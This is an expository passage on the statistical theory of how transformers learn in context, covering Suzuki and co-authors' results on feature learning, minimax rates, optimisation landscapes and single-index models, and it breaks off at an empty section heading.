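# Taiji Suzuki's theory of how transformers learn in context

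## The question, the set-up and the people

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to perform a new task from a few examples in its input, without changing its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Large language models made the ability famous. They are transformers, networks that process a sequence of items called tokens. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) give the example of a prompt that pairs "maison" with "house" and "chat" with "cat", then ends on "chien", which the model follows with "dog".

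Taiji Suzuki, of the University of Tokyo and the Japanese research institute RIKEN, has worked with a changing group of co-authors on a mathematical theory of how transformers learn in context. Their question is largely statistical. They ask how many examples a prompt needs and how far pretraining, the long training phase before anyone uses the model, can reduce that number.

### A prompt made of numbers

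The theory replaces words with numbers. Take inputs with d = 2 coordinates and this prompt:

(1, 1) → 1,  (1, −1) → 3,  (−1, 1) → −3,  (−1, −1) → −1,  (3, 1) → ?

The hidden rule is "twice the first coordinate minus the second", so the answer is 5. The rule is the task, the four labelled pairs are the context, and (3, 1) is the query. The next prompt may follow another rule, and the same network with the same parameters must then give a different answer.

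### The set-up that the papers share

Garg and colleagues turned this kind of prompt into an experiment, which the theoretical papers adopted. For each of T pretraining tasks, a function f is drawn at random from some family. Then n inputs x₁, …, xₙ and a query x are drawn at random, and each input xᵢ has the label yᵢ = f(xᵢ) plus a little noise. The network receives the labelled examples and the query and outputs one number. Pretraining adjusts the parameters to minimise the squared error of that number, averaged over the T prompts.

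The test uses a fresh function from the same family and a prompt with n* examples. What counts is the expected error,

risk = E [ (prediction − f(x))² ],

where the average runs over everything random: the function, the inputs, the noise and the query. Kim, Nakamaki and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers are Minimax Optimal Nonparametric In-Context Learners*, use this squared error and keep n* equal to n. Oko, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Pretrained transformer efficiently learns low-dimensional target functions in-context*, let the two lengths differ, and they score the test by the absolute distance to the noisy label. Their noise is +τ or −τ with equal chance, so even a perfect predictor has an error of τ, and their theorem bounds only the excess over τ.

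The set-up thus has two sample sizes. T determines how well the network can learn what the family of functions has in common, and n* determines how well it can identify the one function behind the prompt. A prompt-only method, such as linear regression on the test examples, can use only the n* examples in the prompt. Every claim that pretraining helps means that the transformer beats such a method at the same n*.

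Garg and colleagues tested whether a pretrained transformer just recalls a similar task from training, using linear functions in 20 dimensions. The transformer's training included 32 million random weight vectors. Picking the best of these for each test prompt would still leave an error of about 0.2, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. The transformer's error with 40 examples was below 0.001.

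### Attention and the MLP layer

A transformer alternates attention layers with MLP layers. An MLP layer transforms each token separately, so it cannot compare one example with another. In the model of Oko and colleagues, it turns an input x into m features. The j-th feature is max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ), where wⱼ and bⱼ are learned in pretraining. Kim and colleagues allow a deep network in its place.

Attention compares the query with the examples. Each example enters as one token that stacks xᵢ on yᵢ, and the query enters with a zero in place of its label. Learned matrices turn each example into a "key" and a "value", and turn the query into a vector to match against the keys. The inner product of that vector with a key is the example's score. Softmax attention exponentiates the scores and divides them by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to one, and then outputs the weighted sum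 of the values. Linear attention uses the raw scores as weights.

For the theory, the authors merge the matrices and let the values carry only the labels. Linear attention on top of features then comes down to one line:

prediction = ⟨ Γ · (1/n) Σ yᵢ φ(xᵢ), φ(x) ⟩

Here φ(x) is the list of m features of x, and Γ is a learned m × m matrix. The formula multiplies each example's features by its label, averages the results over the examples, multiplies the average by Γ, and takes the inner product with the query's features. On the prompt above, with the raw coordinates as features and Γ left out, the average is (2, −1), which is exactly the weights of the hidden rule. Its inner product with the query (3, 1) is 5.

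The result was exact because the four inputs are balanced. If the first coordinate is stretched to ±2 and the rule stays the same, the average becomes (8, −1). A matrix Γ that divides the first entry by 4 corrects this. Γ can therefore encode how the inputs are spread, and pretraining can supply that information because the spread is the same in every prompt.

### One gradient step, and the puzzle it left

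The same line can also be read as one step of gradient descent on the squared error ½ Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)², where w is a vector of weights being fitted to the examples. The gradient is Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ, which equals −Σ yᵢxᵢ at w = 0. A single step of size η from there gives w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ, so the prediction for the query x is η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x). This is linear attention on the raw inputs, with Γ a multiple of the identity matrix. A general Γ corresponds to a "preconditioned" step, one whose size differs by direction.

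Between 2022 and 2023, several groups turned this observation into theorems about linear regression. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022), Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues built transformers by hand that carry out a gradient step or a ridge-regression update. They also found that a trained 16-layer transformer closely matched least squares on noise-free data. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues showed that a single linear-attention layer can carry out the gradient step. When they trained such a layer, its weights matched their construction up to rescaling.

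*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) then proved that one preconditioned step is the best that a single linear-attention layer can do on this problem. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) proved a very similar result with noisy labels. Neither theorem shows whether training reaches this optimum from a random start. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) showed that training does reach it under gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) with a suitable initialisation.

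One step is a weak learning algorithm, though. For inputs with identity covariance and labels without noise, Ahn and colleagues give the optimal step size as n/(n + d + 1). It follows that the expected squared error is (d + 1)/(n + d + 1) of the variance of the target, or 0.34 when d = 20 and n = 40. Least squares recovers such a function perfectly from 20 examples, and the 12-layer transformer of Garg and colleagues reached an error of 0.0006 with 40.

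Oko and colleagues start from the puzzle that the pretrained model does no better than linear regression on the test prompt. However many tasks it is pretrained on, it gains only a well-chosen gradient step. One reason is that the tasks have no common structure for pretraining to find if their weight vectors point evenly in all directions. The other is that a single layer of this kind cannot store a nonlinear regularity. When Mahankali and colleagues replaced the linear functions with nonlinear ones, such as random neural networks, the best single layer still performed one gradient step of *linear* regression. The layer does store the spread of the inputs, which fits with the finding of Zhang and colleagues that their trained layer fails when the input distribution changes at test time.

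Full-sized transformers do benefit from the structure of their pretraining tasks. When Garg and colleagues trained on linear functions with only 3 non-zero weights out of 20, the network beat least squares and came close to the Lasso, a method designed for sparse problems, without being given any explicit information about the sparsity. A theory of in-context learning should explain that gain, but the one-layer linear model cannot.

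### Features from pretraining, coefficients from the prompt

Suzuki's answer is that pretraining and attention learn different parts of a task. In a talk of March 2024, *Feature learning theory in multi-task and in-context learning*, he writes the function of task t as vₜ · f°(x), where the nonlinear features f° are the same for all tasks and the coefficients vₜ are random. Pretraining is meant to estimate f°. His plainest statement of the idea is in the RIKEN poster *Deep Learning Theory Team* (2024), which covers the fiscal year to March 2025. There, pretraining learns features that do not depend on the context, ideally the most efficient basis for the data, and attention estimates the current task's coefficients from the examples.

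Suppose now that every task in the family is a multiple of the product x₁x₂, and the current task is 5x₁x₂. The four inputs from the earlier prompt now have the labels 5, −5, −5 and 5. Averaging labels times raw inputs gives (0, 0), so linear attention without an MLP layer outputs 0 for every query. If pretraining has found the feature φ(x) = x₁x₂, the average of labels times features is 5, and a single example would have been enough to get it. The feature doesn't help with tasks outside the family, such as x₁ alone.

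The division predates the work of Suzuki's group. Von Oswald and colleagues had already shown that MLP layers followed by linear attention amount to fitting a linear model on deep features. *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* (2023) looked for the arrangement in trained transformers and found that lower layers transform the input while upper layers do linear in-context learning. Kim and colleagues cite this finding as their reason for putting the attention layer last. Suzuki's group adds proofs of how many tasks and examples the arrangement needs and, in some cases, of whether gradient-based training finds it.

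In the 2024 papers, all features are fixed before the prompt arrives. Suzuki had relaxed this somewhat by May 2026, when he gave the keynote *Feature Learning in Deep Foundation Models* at the AISTATS conference. His slides still equate the prior knowledge from pretraining with feature learning, but they also describe a second kind of feature learning at test time, in which softmax attention extracts a hidden direction from the prompt.

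### The people and the order of the work

Suzuki is a professor of mathematical informatics whose fields, according to the biography on AISTATS's *Keynote* page (2026), include statistical learning theory, kernel methods and optimisation. He also directs the Deep Learning Theory Team at RIKEN's Center for Advanced Intelligence Project (AIP). He was interested in features before he worked on transformers. *Adaptivity of deep ReLU network for learning in Besov and mixed smooth Besov spaces* (Suzuki 2018, cited in the group's later work as Suzuki 2019) studied ordinary regression, with one unknown function and n noisy observations of it. Besov spaces are families of functions that may be smooth in one region and have spikes or jumps in another. The paper proved that, up to logarithmic factors, deep networks attain the minimax rate in these spaces, which is the fastest rate at which any method's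 worst-case error can shrink. Kernel ridge regression, and any other method whose prediction is linear in the labels, falls short of that rate when the smoothness is uneven enough. Suzuki's explanation was that a deep network adapts its features to the target, which a linear method cannot do.

For a function of smoothness s in d dimensions, that rate is n^(−2s/(2s+d)). With s = 2 and d = 20, the exponent is −1/6, so halving the error takes 64 times as much data. Takakura and Suzuki (2023), in *Approximation and Estimation Ability of Transformers for Sequence-to-Sequence Functions*, studied the case where the input is an infinite sequence of tokens and d is infinite. They assumed that the target varies sharply along only a few coordinates and that distant tokens have little effect. Under these assumptions, the squared error of the best-fitting transformer shrinks as n^(−2a/(2a+1)), up to logarithmic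 factors, where a measures smoothness. This rate does not depend on the length of the input.

Their second theorem gives nearly the same rate when the important tokens are in different places in different inputs. In its construction, the first layer scores each token's importance. Softmax attention then picks out tokens in order of importance, using a positional code to mark those already taken.

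To check the assumption, Takakura and Suzuki divided each of two zebra photographs into 196 patches and masked them one by one, always choosing the patch whose removal best preserved a pretrained image classifier's correct answer. The classifier still recognised the zebra with about 90% of the image masked, and the remaining patches were in different places in the two photographs. Because the patches were chosen to preserve the answer, the test shows that a few patches can be enough, but not that the classifier relies on only a few. The theorems also leave open whether training finds the best-fitting network, a question that comes up again in the work on in-context learning.

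That work began to appear in 2024, mostly at the machine-learning conferences ICML and NeurIPS:

- Juno Kim (University of Tokyo and RIKEN AIP) and Suzuki studied whether gradient-based training can find the shared features at all (ICML 2024).
- Kim, Tai Nakamaki (University of Tokyo) and Suzuki asked how small the error can get, and proved that with enough pretraining tasks a transformer attains nearly the minimax rate (NeurIPS 2024).
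- Kazusato Oko, Yujin Song, Suzuki and Denny Wu turned to functions that depend on a single hidden direction, and tied the necessary prompt length to the dimension r of a subspace that the tasks share (NeurIPS 2024). Oko was then at Berkeley and RIKEN AIP, Song at Tokyo and RIKEN AIP, and Wu at New York University and the Flatiron Institute.
- Naoki Nishikawa, a part-time researcher on the RIKEN team, was first author of the sequel with the same four, which brings in softmax attention and shortens the prompt further (ICML 2025).
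- Tomoya Wakayama, whom RIKEN's *Deep Learning Theory Team* page lists as a postdoctoral researcher, and Suzuki recast in-context learning as Bayesian inference (ICML 2026).

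## The best achievable error, and whether training reaches it

Kim and colleagues worked out how the error on a new task depends on the two sample sizes, T and n, for a deep network that computes the m features, followed by one linear-attention layer. They assume pretraining finds the best parameters for the T training prompts and do not analyze how.

### Tasks built from bumps

What the tasks share is a list of basis functions ψⱼ, and each task draws its own coefficients βⱼ:

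f(x) = β₁ψ₁(x) + β₂ψ₂(x) + …

In the main theorem, the ψⱼ are B-spline wavelets, smooth bumps pieced together from polynomials. They come in levels, and the bumps at level k are about 2^(−k) wide, so it takes about 2^(kd) of them to cover a d-dimensional cube. Any coarse bump is an exact sum of finer ones, so the network needs only the m bumps of a single level.

The coefficients determine how smooth the function is, because small coefficients at the fine levels mean little fine detail. A Besov space of smoothness α contains the functions whose coefficients shrink fast enough from level to level, and a larger α requires faster shrinking. A second index, p, sets how to average the coefficients within a level. For p = ∞ the limit applies to the largest coefficient, so the function must be equally smooth everywhere. For small p only the average matters, so a few large coefficients can form a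 spike. The theorem covers p ≥ 2.

The minimax rate, n^(−2α/(2α+d)), applies to the worst function in the space, but the transformer's error is averaged over random tasks, which could be much easier. Kim and colleagues guard against this by letting the random coefficients be as large as the space permits, up to a logarithmic factor.

### Three sources of error

Leaving out constants, and provided that n is at least of order m log m, Kim and colleagues prove that

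error ≲ m^(−2α/d) + (m log m)/n + (m² log m)/T.

The first term is the detail that m bumps cannot represent. Each bump is about m^(−1/d) wide, and anything finer is lost.

The second term is the error from estimating m coefficients from n noisy examples. Least squares would estimate them by inverting a matrix of average products of features, computed from the prompt. A single attention layer cannot invert a matrix that changes with every prompt. The proof therefore sets Γ to roughly the inverse of the same matrix averaged over the whole input distribution, which pretraining can store. The two matrices are close when n is well above m log m, and the remaining difference accounts for most of this term.

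The third term comes from pretraining. Each prompt contains only one task, so the proof treats a whole prompt as one data point, and the term contains T rather than nT. The m² is the number of entries in Γ. Each bump needs only a small network and so adds little to the term, which is why Kim and colleagues suggest that a low-rank Γ would need fewer tasks.

Adding features shrinks the first term and increases the other two. Setting m^(−2α/d) equal to m/n gives m = n^(d/(2α+d)). Both terms then equal n^(−2α/(2α+d)), which is the minimax rate. The third term is no larger as long as T is at least n·m.

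If α = 2, d = 4 and n = 10,000, the best number of features is 10,000^(1/2) = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. The first term is 1/100 and the second is 100/10,000, so the error is about 0.01. Keeping the third term at 0.01 takes a million tasks. With only 1,000 tasks, the best choice would be 10 features, and the bound would stay at about 0.1 however long the prompt was.

In this setting, pretraining does not improve the rate over a prompt-only method, because anyone who knows that the function is smooth can fit the same bumps directly to the test prompt. Kim and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound for every method that sees both the T earlier tasks and the prompt.

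The dependence on d is weaker when the function is rough in only a few directions. If αᵢ is the smoothness along coordinate i, the rate becomes n^(−2a/(2a+1)), where 1/a is the sum of the 1/αᵢ. In the example, raising the smoothness from 2 to 20 in three of the four directions lowers the error from 0.01 to about 0.001. Another theorem replaces the deep network with a transformer and allows each input xᵢ to be an infinite sequence itself, as in Takakura and Suzuki's earlier work.

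Kawata and Suzuki (2026), in *Transformers as Measure-Theoretic Associative Memory*, allow arbitrarily long contexts by treating the context as a probability distribution over tokens. This distribution is a mixture of several components, and the network has to recall the one that belongs to the query and predict from it. They prove that, under an assumption about the spectrum of the input densities, the error of a shallow transformer with learned softmax attention shrinks with the best possible exponent.

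Kim and colleagues tested their model on random sums of wavelets with d = 8 and α = 1, alongside a version that uses softmax attention and an ordinary transformer with two encoder layers. With 512 tasks and 512 examples per prompt, all three reached almost zero training loss along similar curves. In further runs, wider networks and longer prompts lowered the error, and, up to a point, more tasks narrowed the gap between training and test error. Kim and colleagues say the largest networks probably did not reach the best parameters.

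These trends agree with the bound but test the rate only weakly. For this d and α, the error should shrink as n^(−0.2), so doubling the prompt length would lower it by only 13%, and the paper reports no fitted exponent. The condition T ≥ n·m would also require about 75,000 tasks at n = 512, again ignoring constants.

### When pretraining has to find the basis

Pretraining can do more if the basis functions are unknown and rougher than the bumps. Suppose they have only smoothness τ = 1, while the coefficients still shrink as fast as before. A prompt-only method doesn't have the basis and can use only the fact that the target has smoothness 1. Its minimax rate is n^(−2τ/(2τ+d)), which is about 0.046 for d = 4 and n = 10,000. A transformer that has learned the basis in pretraining only needs to estimate 100 coefficients, so its error goes back to 0.01, a gain that the linear theory could not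 produce.

The upper bound guarantees it only when the number of tasks T is very large. The third term becomes m^(1+α/τ+d/τ) log³ m / T, or m⁷/T in the example, ignoring logarithms. The exponent is so large because small errors in the 100 features add up, so the proof needs each feature to be accurate to about 0.001. Approximating a function of smoothness 1 in four dimensions that closely takes about 1,000⁴ = 10¹² bumps, and there are 100 such functions to learn. Keeping the term at 0.01 takes n⁴ = 10¹⁶ tasks. With fewer than about 5 × 10¹⁰ tasks, the bound is worse than the prompt-only method's 0.046.

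Kim and colleagues also derive a lower bound for any method that learns from earlier tasks:

error ≳ n^(−2α/(2α+d)) + (nT)^(−2τ/(2τ+d)).

If T is a small constant, the second part is the slow prompt-only rate, so a few tasks cannot be enough. But the second part falls to 0.01 once nT reaches a million, which takes only 100 tasks.

So these bounds place the number of tasks needed for the fast rate somewhere between 100 and 10¹⁶. In experiments on linear regression, Raventós and colleagues (2023) found that in-context learning emerged only above a certain task diversity, and Kim and colleagues present their bounds as consistent with such a threshold. The bounds support the idea that having too few tasks hurts performance, but they don't locate the threshold or show that the change is sudden.

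Part of the gap may be slack in the upper bound, which applies to one kind of network and one way of counting its complexity. It is also possible that no method attains the lower bound, a question the paper leaves open. The two bounds also apply to slightly different problems, because the proof of the lower bound gives each basis function its own block of input variables.

The size of the gap affects what one can conclude about language models. Kim and colleagues argue that T is practically infinite for these models because they are trained on so much text. That is plausible if a million tasks are required, but much less plausible if the number is 10¹⁶. The requirement also grows quickly with the dimension. For d = 20, the upper bound requires more than n¹⁹ tasks.

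### The same rate with fewer tasks

Ching, Popescu and colleagues at Cambridge and ETH Zürich have since found a much more efficient construction for the case without an unknown basis. Their 2026 paper, *Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers*, studies Hölder functions, which are equally smooth everywhere (roughly the case p = ∞). The construction reaches the minimax rate without the extra logarithm, using on the order of log n parameters and n^(2α/(2α+d)) log³ n pretraining prompts.

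Their transformer imitates local polynomial regression, a classical method. This method fits a polynomial to the examples by least squares, giving more weight to those near the query, and predicts the polynomial's value at the query. Three blocks of attention and MLP layers first subtract the query from every input, rescale the differences and compute the weights. About log n further blocks multiply coordinates together to form the terms of the polynomial. A final group of about log n blocks runs gradient descent on the weighted least-squares problem. This many steps are enough because each one shrinks the remaining error by a constant factor.

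Kim and colleagues need 100 bumps in the running example because the bumps have to cover the whole cube. With recentring, the same polynomial terms serve for every query, and there are only 15 of them. Because there are fewer parameters to fit, pretraining needs fewer tasks, about 80,000 in the example when the logarithms are counted, compared with about 9 million for Kim and colleagues. The number of parameters grows only as log n, through the number of blocks, but each block has about 139,000 parameters in this example with the layer widths in the theorem.

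Since local polynomial regression is a prompt-only method, the theorem shows that a transformer can match such methods, but not whether pretraining can improve on them. The simulations of Ching and colleagues suggest that it can. They trained a 12-block transformer on 32 million prompts with d = 3 and α = 3, then tested it with 15 to 35 examples. Its error fell with n much as that of a carefully tuned local polynomial estimator did, but was lower throughout. This is probably because the test functions came from the same random Fourier series as the training functions, and the classical estimator cannot use that information.

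### Features that cannot follow a spike

The model of Kim and colleagues uses fixed features, which are inefficient when p is below 2 and the functions may have spikes. More pretraining cannot remove this weakness. Representing a spike takes fine bumps only at the spike's location, which differs from task to task. A fixed list has to include fine bumps everywhere, and the model must then get coefficients for all of them from the prompt.

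By a known approximation result, whatever m features one chooses, some function in the space is at least order m^(−α/d + 1/p − 1/2) away from every weighted sum of them. For p of 2 or more, the best distance is of order m^(−α/d), so the extra 1/p − 1/2 in the exponent is the penalty for fixing the features when p is below 2. With d = 1, α = 1.5, p = 1 and n = 10,000, the best error with fixed features is about 0.002, twice the minimax value of 0.001. In ordinary regression, the adaptive deep networks in Suzuki's 2018 paper avoid this penalty.

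Kim and colleagues describe this as a limit on in-context learning and every other meta-learning method, since none updates its parameters at inference. That seems too broad, because the approximation result applies only to predictions that are weighted sums of a fixed list of features. A transformer with several attention layers can compute new features from the prompt without changing any parameters. Ching and colleagues' construction already does this with the query, and Suzuki's later work does it with softmax attention.

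### Does training find the best parameters?

All these rates assume that pretraining ends at or near the best parameters. The loss is not convex, so gradient descent could in principle get stuck elsewhere. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Learn Nonlinear Features In Context*, gave a partial answer for a simpler model, a two-layer MLP that computes m features, followed by linear attention. Each task is a random weighted sum of m true features. They let the number of tasks and the prompt length be infinite, which removes all sampling error and leaves only the question of optimisation.

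They also let the MLP be infinitely wide. Its output is an average over neurons, each of which computes a·σ(w·x) for a vector a, a weight vector w and a smooth, bounded function σ. In this mean-field limit, no single neuron matters, so the distribution of the pairs (a, w) describes the network, and training changes that distribution. For an ordinary network, the limit makes the problem convex, because the output is linear in the distribution. With attention, the problem is no longer convex, because the features enter the prediction twice, once for the examples and once for the query.

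The analysis avoids this difficulty by assuming that attention learns much faster than the MLP. With the features fixed, finding the best attention matrix is a least-squares problem, which gradient descent solves easily. The remaining loss depends only on the features and measures the part of the true features that no linear function of the learned ones can predict. It is zero exactly when the learned features are an invertible linear mixture of the true ones.

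A case with one feature shows why this loss has no false minima. If the true feature u and the learned feature v are uncorrelated and equally large on average, v is useless and the loss is at its maximum. Replacing v by (1 − s)v + su, which mixes in a share s of the true feature, lowers the loss by the fraction s²/((1 − s)² + s²), or about 1% for s = 0.1 and 50% for s = 0.5. At s = 0 the slope is zero, so gradient descent started exactly there would not move. But the loss curves downwards on both sides, so any small push is enough to get away.

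Kim and Suzuki prove that the general case is similar. From any set of learned features that is not yet optimal, they consider mixing in a rotated copy of the true ones. Reversing the sign of the rotation reverses the slope of the loss, so unless the slope is zero for every rotation, some rotation leads downhill. If it is zero for all of them, then the learned features miss some combination of the true features entirely, and the loss curves downwards in some direction. Every stationary point is therefore either a global optimum or a point that training can escape. (The proof sets aside degenerate networks whose features are linearly dependent.)

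It is harder to establish that training does escape. Kim and Suzuki show that training ends at such a point only from a thin set of starting distributions, and conclude that it "almost always" avoids these points. They concede that the argument is partly formal, because the space of distributions has no standard measure that would give "almost always" an exact meaning.

The convergence times are for a modified training procedure that occasionally replaces a small share of the neurons with random ones. Once the loss is below roughly half the strength of the weakest true feature, it falls to ε in time of order m²/ε, regardless of the input dimension. Above that threshold, the guaranteed progress near a saddle depends on how closely the current direction of movement already aligns with the escape direction.

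The result does not directly apply to the rates above. Kim and colleagues use a deep network, finite prompts and a number of features that grows with n, while Kim and Suzuki need the network to have exactly as many features as the tasks. Some of Kim and Suzuki's estimates near saddles also require the learned features to stay well away from linear dependence during training. This held in their experiments, where the quantity that measures it never changed by more than 25% within a training phase. They also report experiments supporting the idea that the learned features help with new tasks that depend on them nonlinearly, a case the theorem does not cover.

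## Learning functions that depend on one hidden direction

The rates of Kim and colleagues assume that training succeeds, and the landscape result of Kim and Suzuki assumes unlimited data. For a narrower family of functions, Suzuki's group has proved both how much data gradient-based pretraining needs and how short the test prompt can then be.

Each task in this family is a single-index model,

y = σ(⟨x, β⟩) + noise,

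where x is a standard Gaussian vector in d dimensions and β is a vector of length 1. The label depends on x only through its coordinate along β, and the link function σ, a polynomial, turns that coordinate into the label. Every task has its own β, but all of them lie in the same r-dimensional subspace, with r much smaller than d. Pretraining can find the subspace, and the prompt has to reveal β.

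A method that learns only from the prompt has to estimate all d entries of β, so it needs at least on the order of d examples. Once a network has found the subspace, only r unknowns are left.

### Three exponents

How hard it is to find β depends on σ. For Gaussian inputs, the convenient building blocks are the Hermite polynomials: He₁(z) = z, He₂(z) = z² − 1, He₃(z) = z³ − 3z and so on. They are uncorrelated with one another when z is Gaussian, and every polynomial is a weighted sum of them. Three numbers then describe σ:

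- The degree P is the highest degree in the sum.
- The information exponent Q is the lowest degree in the sum, leaving out the constant.
- The generative exponent g is the lowest information exponent that one can reach by first applying some function to the label.

For example, if σ(z) = z³ − 3z, which is He₃, then P = Q = 3. Without noise, the average of y·z is E[z⁴] − 3E[z²] = 3 − 3 = 0. The labels are therefore uncorrelated with the hidden coordinate, and averaging labels times inputs, as linear attention does, gives zero in every direction. But the average of y³·z is 324, so averaging cubed labels times inputs reveals the hidden direction, and g = 1. Adding a multiple of He₄ to σ would raise P to 4 without changing Q or g. For any polynomial σ, g is 2 if σ is even and 1 otherwise.

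Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?* that linear attention without an MLP layer extracts only the He₁ part of a single-index function, and the rest acts as extra noise.

The exponents also determine how many examples prompt-only methods need. Kernel methods, which use a fixed list of features, need about d^P. Correlational methods, which use the labels only through averages of the label times some function of the input, need at least about d^(Q/2). Methods that transform the labels first can get close to the minimum, which is of order d. For the cubic with d = 100, these figures are a million, a thousand and a hundred examples respectively, ignoring constants.

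### One gradient step finds the subspace

Oko and colleagues pretrain their network, an MLP layer with m features followed by linear attention, in two stages. They first take a single gradient step on the randomly initialized MLP weights. They then freeze those weights, draw new biases and fit the attention matrix Γ by ridge regression, which is a convex problem.

One step is enough to make all m features depend almost only on the r dimensions of the shared subspace. Weight decay cancels the random starting weights, so each weight vector ends up roughly proportional to its gradient. The gradient is an average over tasks, and every task's labels depend only on directions inside the shared subspace, so the gradient's leading term is the projection of the starting weight vector onto that subspace.

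The amount of data this step needs depends on Q. A random unit vector w in d dimensions has an overlap of about 1/√d with β, and the correlation between He_Q(⟨w, x⟩) and He_Q(⟨β, x⟩) is that overlap to the power Q. With d = 100 and Q = 3, the correlation is about 0.001, and detecting it above the noise takes on the order of d^Q, or a million, samples. The theorem requires more than this, with about d^(Q+1)·r^Q tasks and about d^(2Q+1)·r examples across all tasks. Oko and colleagues also assume Q ≥ 2, because a linear part in σ would dominate the gradient and hide most of the subspace.

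In the second stage, attention has to estimate the current task's function. Inside the subspace, any such function is a weighted sum of about r^P products of Hermite polynomials. For degree 3 there are 120 of these products in r = 8 variables, compared with 5,984 in d = 32 variables. The proof builds a matrix Γ that combines the MLP features into these products, so that attention can estimate their coefficients from the prompt. The fitted matrix then does nearly as well. With T and n counting the tasks and examples per prompt in this second stage, and leaving out logarithms, Oko and colleagues prove that

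error − τ ≲ √( r^(3P)/m + r^(4P)·(1/T + 1/n + 1/n*) ),

where τ is the size of the label noise. The dimension d enters only the cost of the first stage.

### How large is the advantage?

If r stays fixed while d grows, the transformer eventually needs fewer examples than any prompt-only method, but the bound guarantees this only at very large d. The error bound is small only once n* exceeds r^(4P). This threshold is lower than the kernel rate d^P only if d is larger than r⁴, which is 4,096 for r = 8. To beat every prompt-only method, d must be larger than r^(4P), which is about 69 billion for r = 8 and P = 3. The theorem also allows r to grow like √d, in which case r^(4P) grows like d^(2P), which is worse than the kernel rate at any d.

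Part of this comes from a loose bound in the proof. For the matrix Γ that Oko and colleagues construct by hand, the corresponding term is only r^(2P)/n. If the fitted matrix were as good, the transformer would overtake kernel methods at d = r² = 64.

In their experiments, they trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style network with 22.3 million parameters for 100,000 steps on random polynomials with Q = 2 and P = 4. With r = 8, the error curves for d = 16, 32 and 64 overlapped. With d fixed, the network needed more examples as r increased from 2 to 4 to 8. The theorem predicts this pattern, but only for prompts far longer than those tested, since r^(4P) is about 3 × 10¹⁴ for r = 8 and P = 4. The network also has many softmax layers, all trained together, so the experiment supports the conclusion about r and d more than it supports the two-stage mechanism.

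Oko and colleagues also compared the transformer with kernel ridge regression and a two-layer neural network, both fitted only to the test prompt. On degree-3 functions with r = 8, the transformer reached a low error with fewer examples than either baseline, and both baselines got much worse when d rose from 16 to 32.

Neither baseline had pretraining data. The comparison shows that pretraining on the right family of functions can replace many examples, but it doesn't show whether the transformer uses a prompt better than a classical method restricted to the same subspace. Oh, Huang and Suzuki (2025) came closer to testing that in *Mamba Can Learn Low-Dimensional Targets In-Context via Test-Time Feature Learning*. They gave kernel ridge regression only the 8 relevant coordinates out of 32, and a 6-layer GPT-2 still beat it on prompts of up to 40 examples, so knowing the subspace does not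 fully explain the transformer's advantage. However, every task had the same cubic link function, which the transformer could also have learned in pretraining, and the kernel's bandwidth and ridge parameter were simply set to 1.

### Softmax attention finds the direction

A single-index function has only about r unknowns once the subspace and σ are known, yet the model of Oko and colleagues estimates about r^P coefficients because its features are fixed. Kernel regression inside the subspace has the same limitation. Nishikawa, Song and colleagues (2025) proved in *Nonlinear transformers can perform inference-time feature learning* that softmax attention can avoid this limitation by extracting β from the prompt.

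Their network applies attention to the raw inputs first and the MLP layer afterwards. The query carries a 1 in its label slot instead of a 0, so each example's label becomes part of its score, xᵢ·Γx + yᵢ. With a constant ρ, the "temperature", the output of the attention layer is

Σ yᵢ e^(yᵢ/ρ) e^(xᵢ·Γx/ρ) / Σ e^(yᵢ/ρ) e^(xᵢ·Γx/ρ).

The exponential helps because it contains every power of the label: e^(y/ρ) = 1 + y/ρ + y²/(2ρ²) + … For the cubic, y³ is correlated with the hidden coordinate even though y is not, and the softmax weights include y³. Nishikawa and colleagues prove that y·e^(y/ρ), with extreme values clipped, has information exponent g, however large Q is. The other exponential, e^(xᵢ·Γx/ρ), likewise contains every power of the match between example and query, including the g-th.

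The attention output is then approximately

a + b·(⟨x, β⟩/√r)^g

for two constants a and b. If g = 1, this is the query's hidden coordinate, shifted and rescaled, and the MLP layer only has to apply σ to it. If σ is even, the output contains the square of the coordinate, which is enough because an even polynomial is a function of z². The network has computed a new feature from the prompt without changing a parameter, which gets around the limit on fixed features.

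Pretraining again starts with one gradient step, this time on Γ, which makes Γ approximately a multiple of the projection onto the shared subspace. Ridge regression then fits the output weights of the MLP layer. In his 2026 keynote, Suzuki says the method needs r^(3g/2) examples at test time, and the gradient step needs r²·d^(Q+2) tasks with that many examples each.

For the cubic with r = 8, the test prompt needs about 23 examples, again leaving out constants and logarithms, so the guaranteed advantage over every prompt-only method begins at around d = 23 instead of 69 billion. For an even link function, it begins at d = 512. Pretraining on the cubic with d = 32 still requires about two billion tasks with two billion examples each. The exponent Q remains in this requirement because the softmax transforms only the labels in the context, so the query's label enters the gradient of the squared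 error untransformed.

The two theorems cover different tasks, however. Oko and colleagues allow each task its own link function, while Nishikawa and colleagues assume one link function σ for all tasks, which the MLP layer stores during pretraining. This difference probably explains little of the gap in prompt length, since fitting a polynomial of fixed degree takes few examples once β is known. But the theorem of Nishikawa and colleagues gives no guarantee for a task with a new σ.

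Nishikawa and colleagues also trained a 6-layer GPT-2 on the cubic with r = d and recorded the smallest number of prompt examples that brought the error below a threshold. This number grew roughly as d^1.13 to d^1.16, compared with d³ for kernel methods and at least d^1.5 for correlational ones. With r = d there is no smaller subspace to find, so the network could only learn σ and how to use a prompt from pretraining.

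The measured exponent is lower than the proved one. At r = d, the theorem gives d^1.5 for the cubic, which only matches the correlational limit. In general, r^(3g/2) is less than r^(Q/2) only if Q > 3g. Otherwise, the theorem does not show that softmax attention beats a correlational method that already works inside the subspace.

### Updating the network at test time

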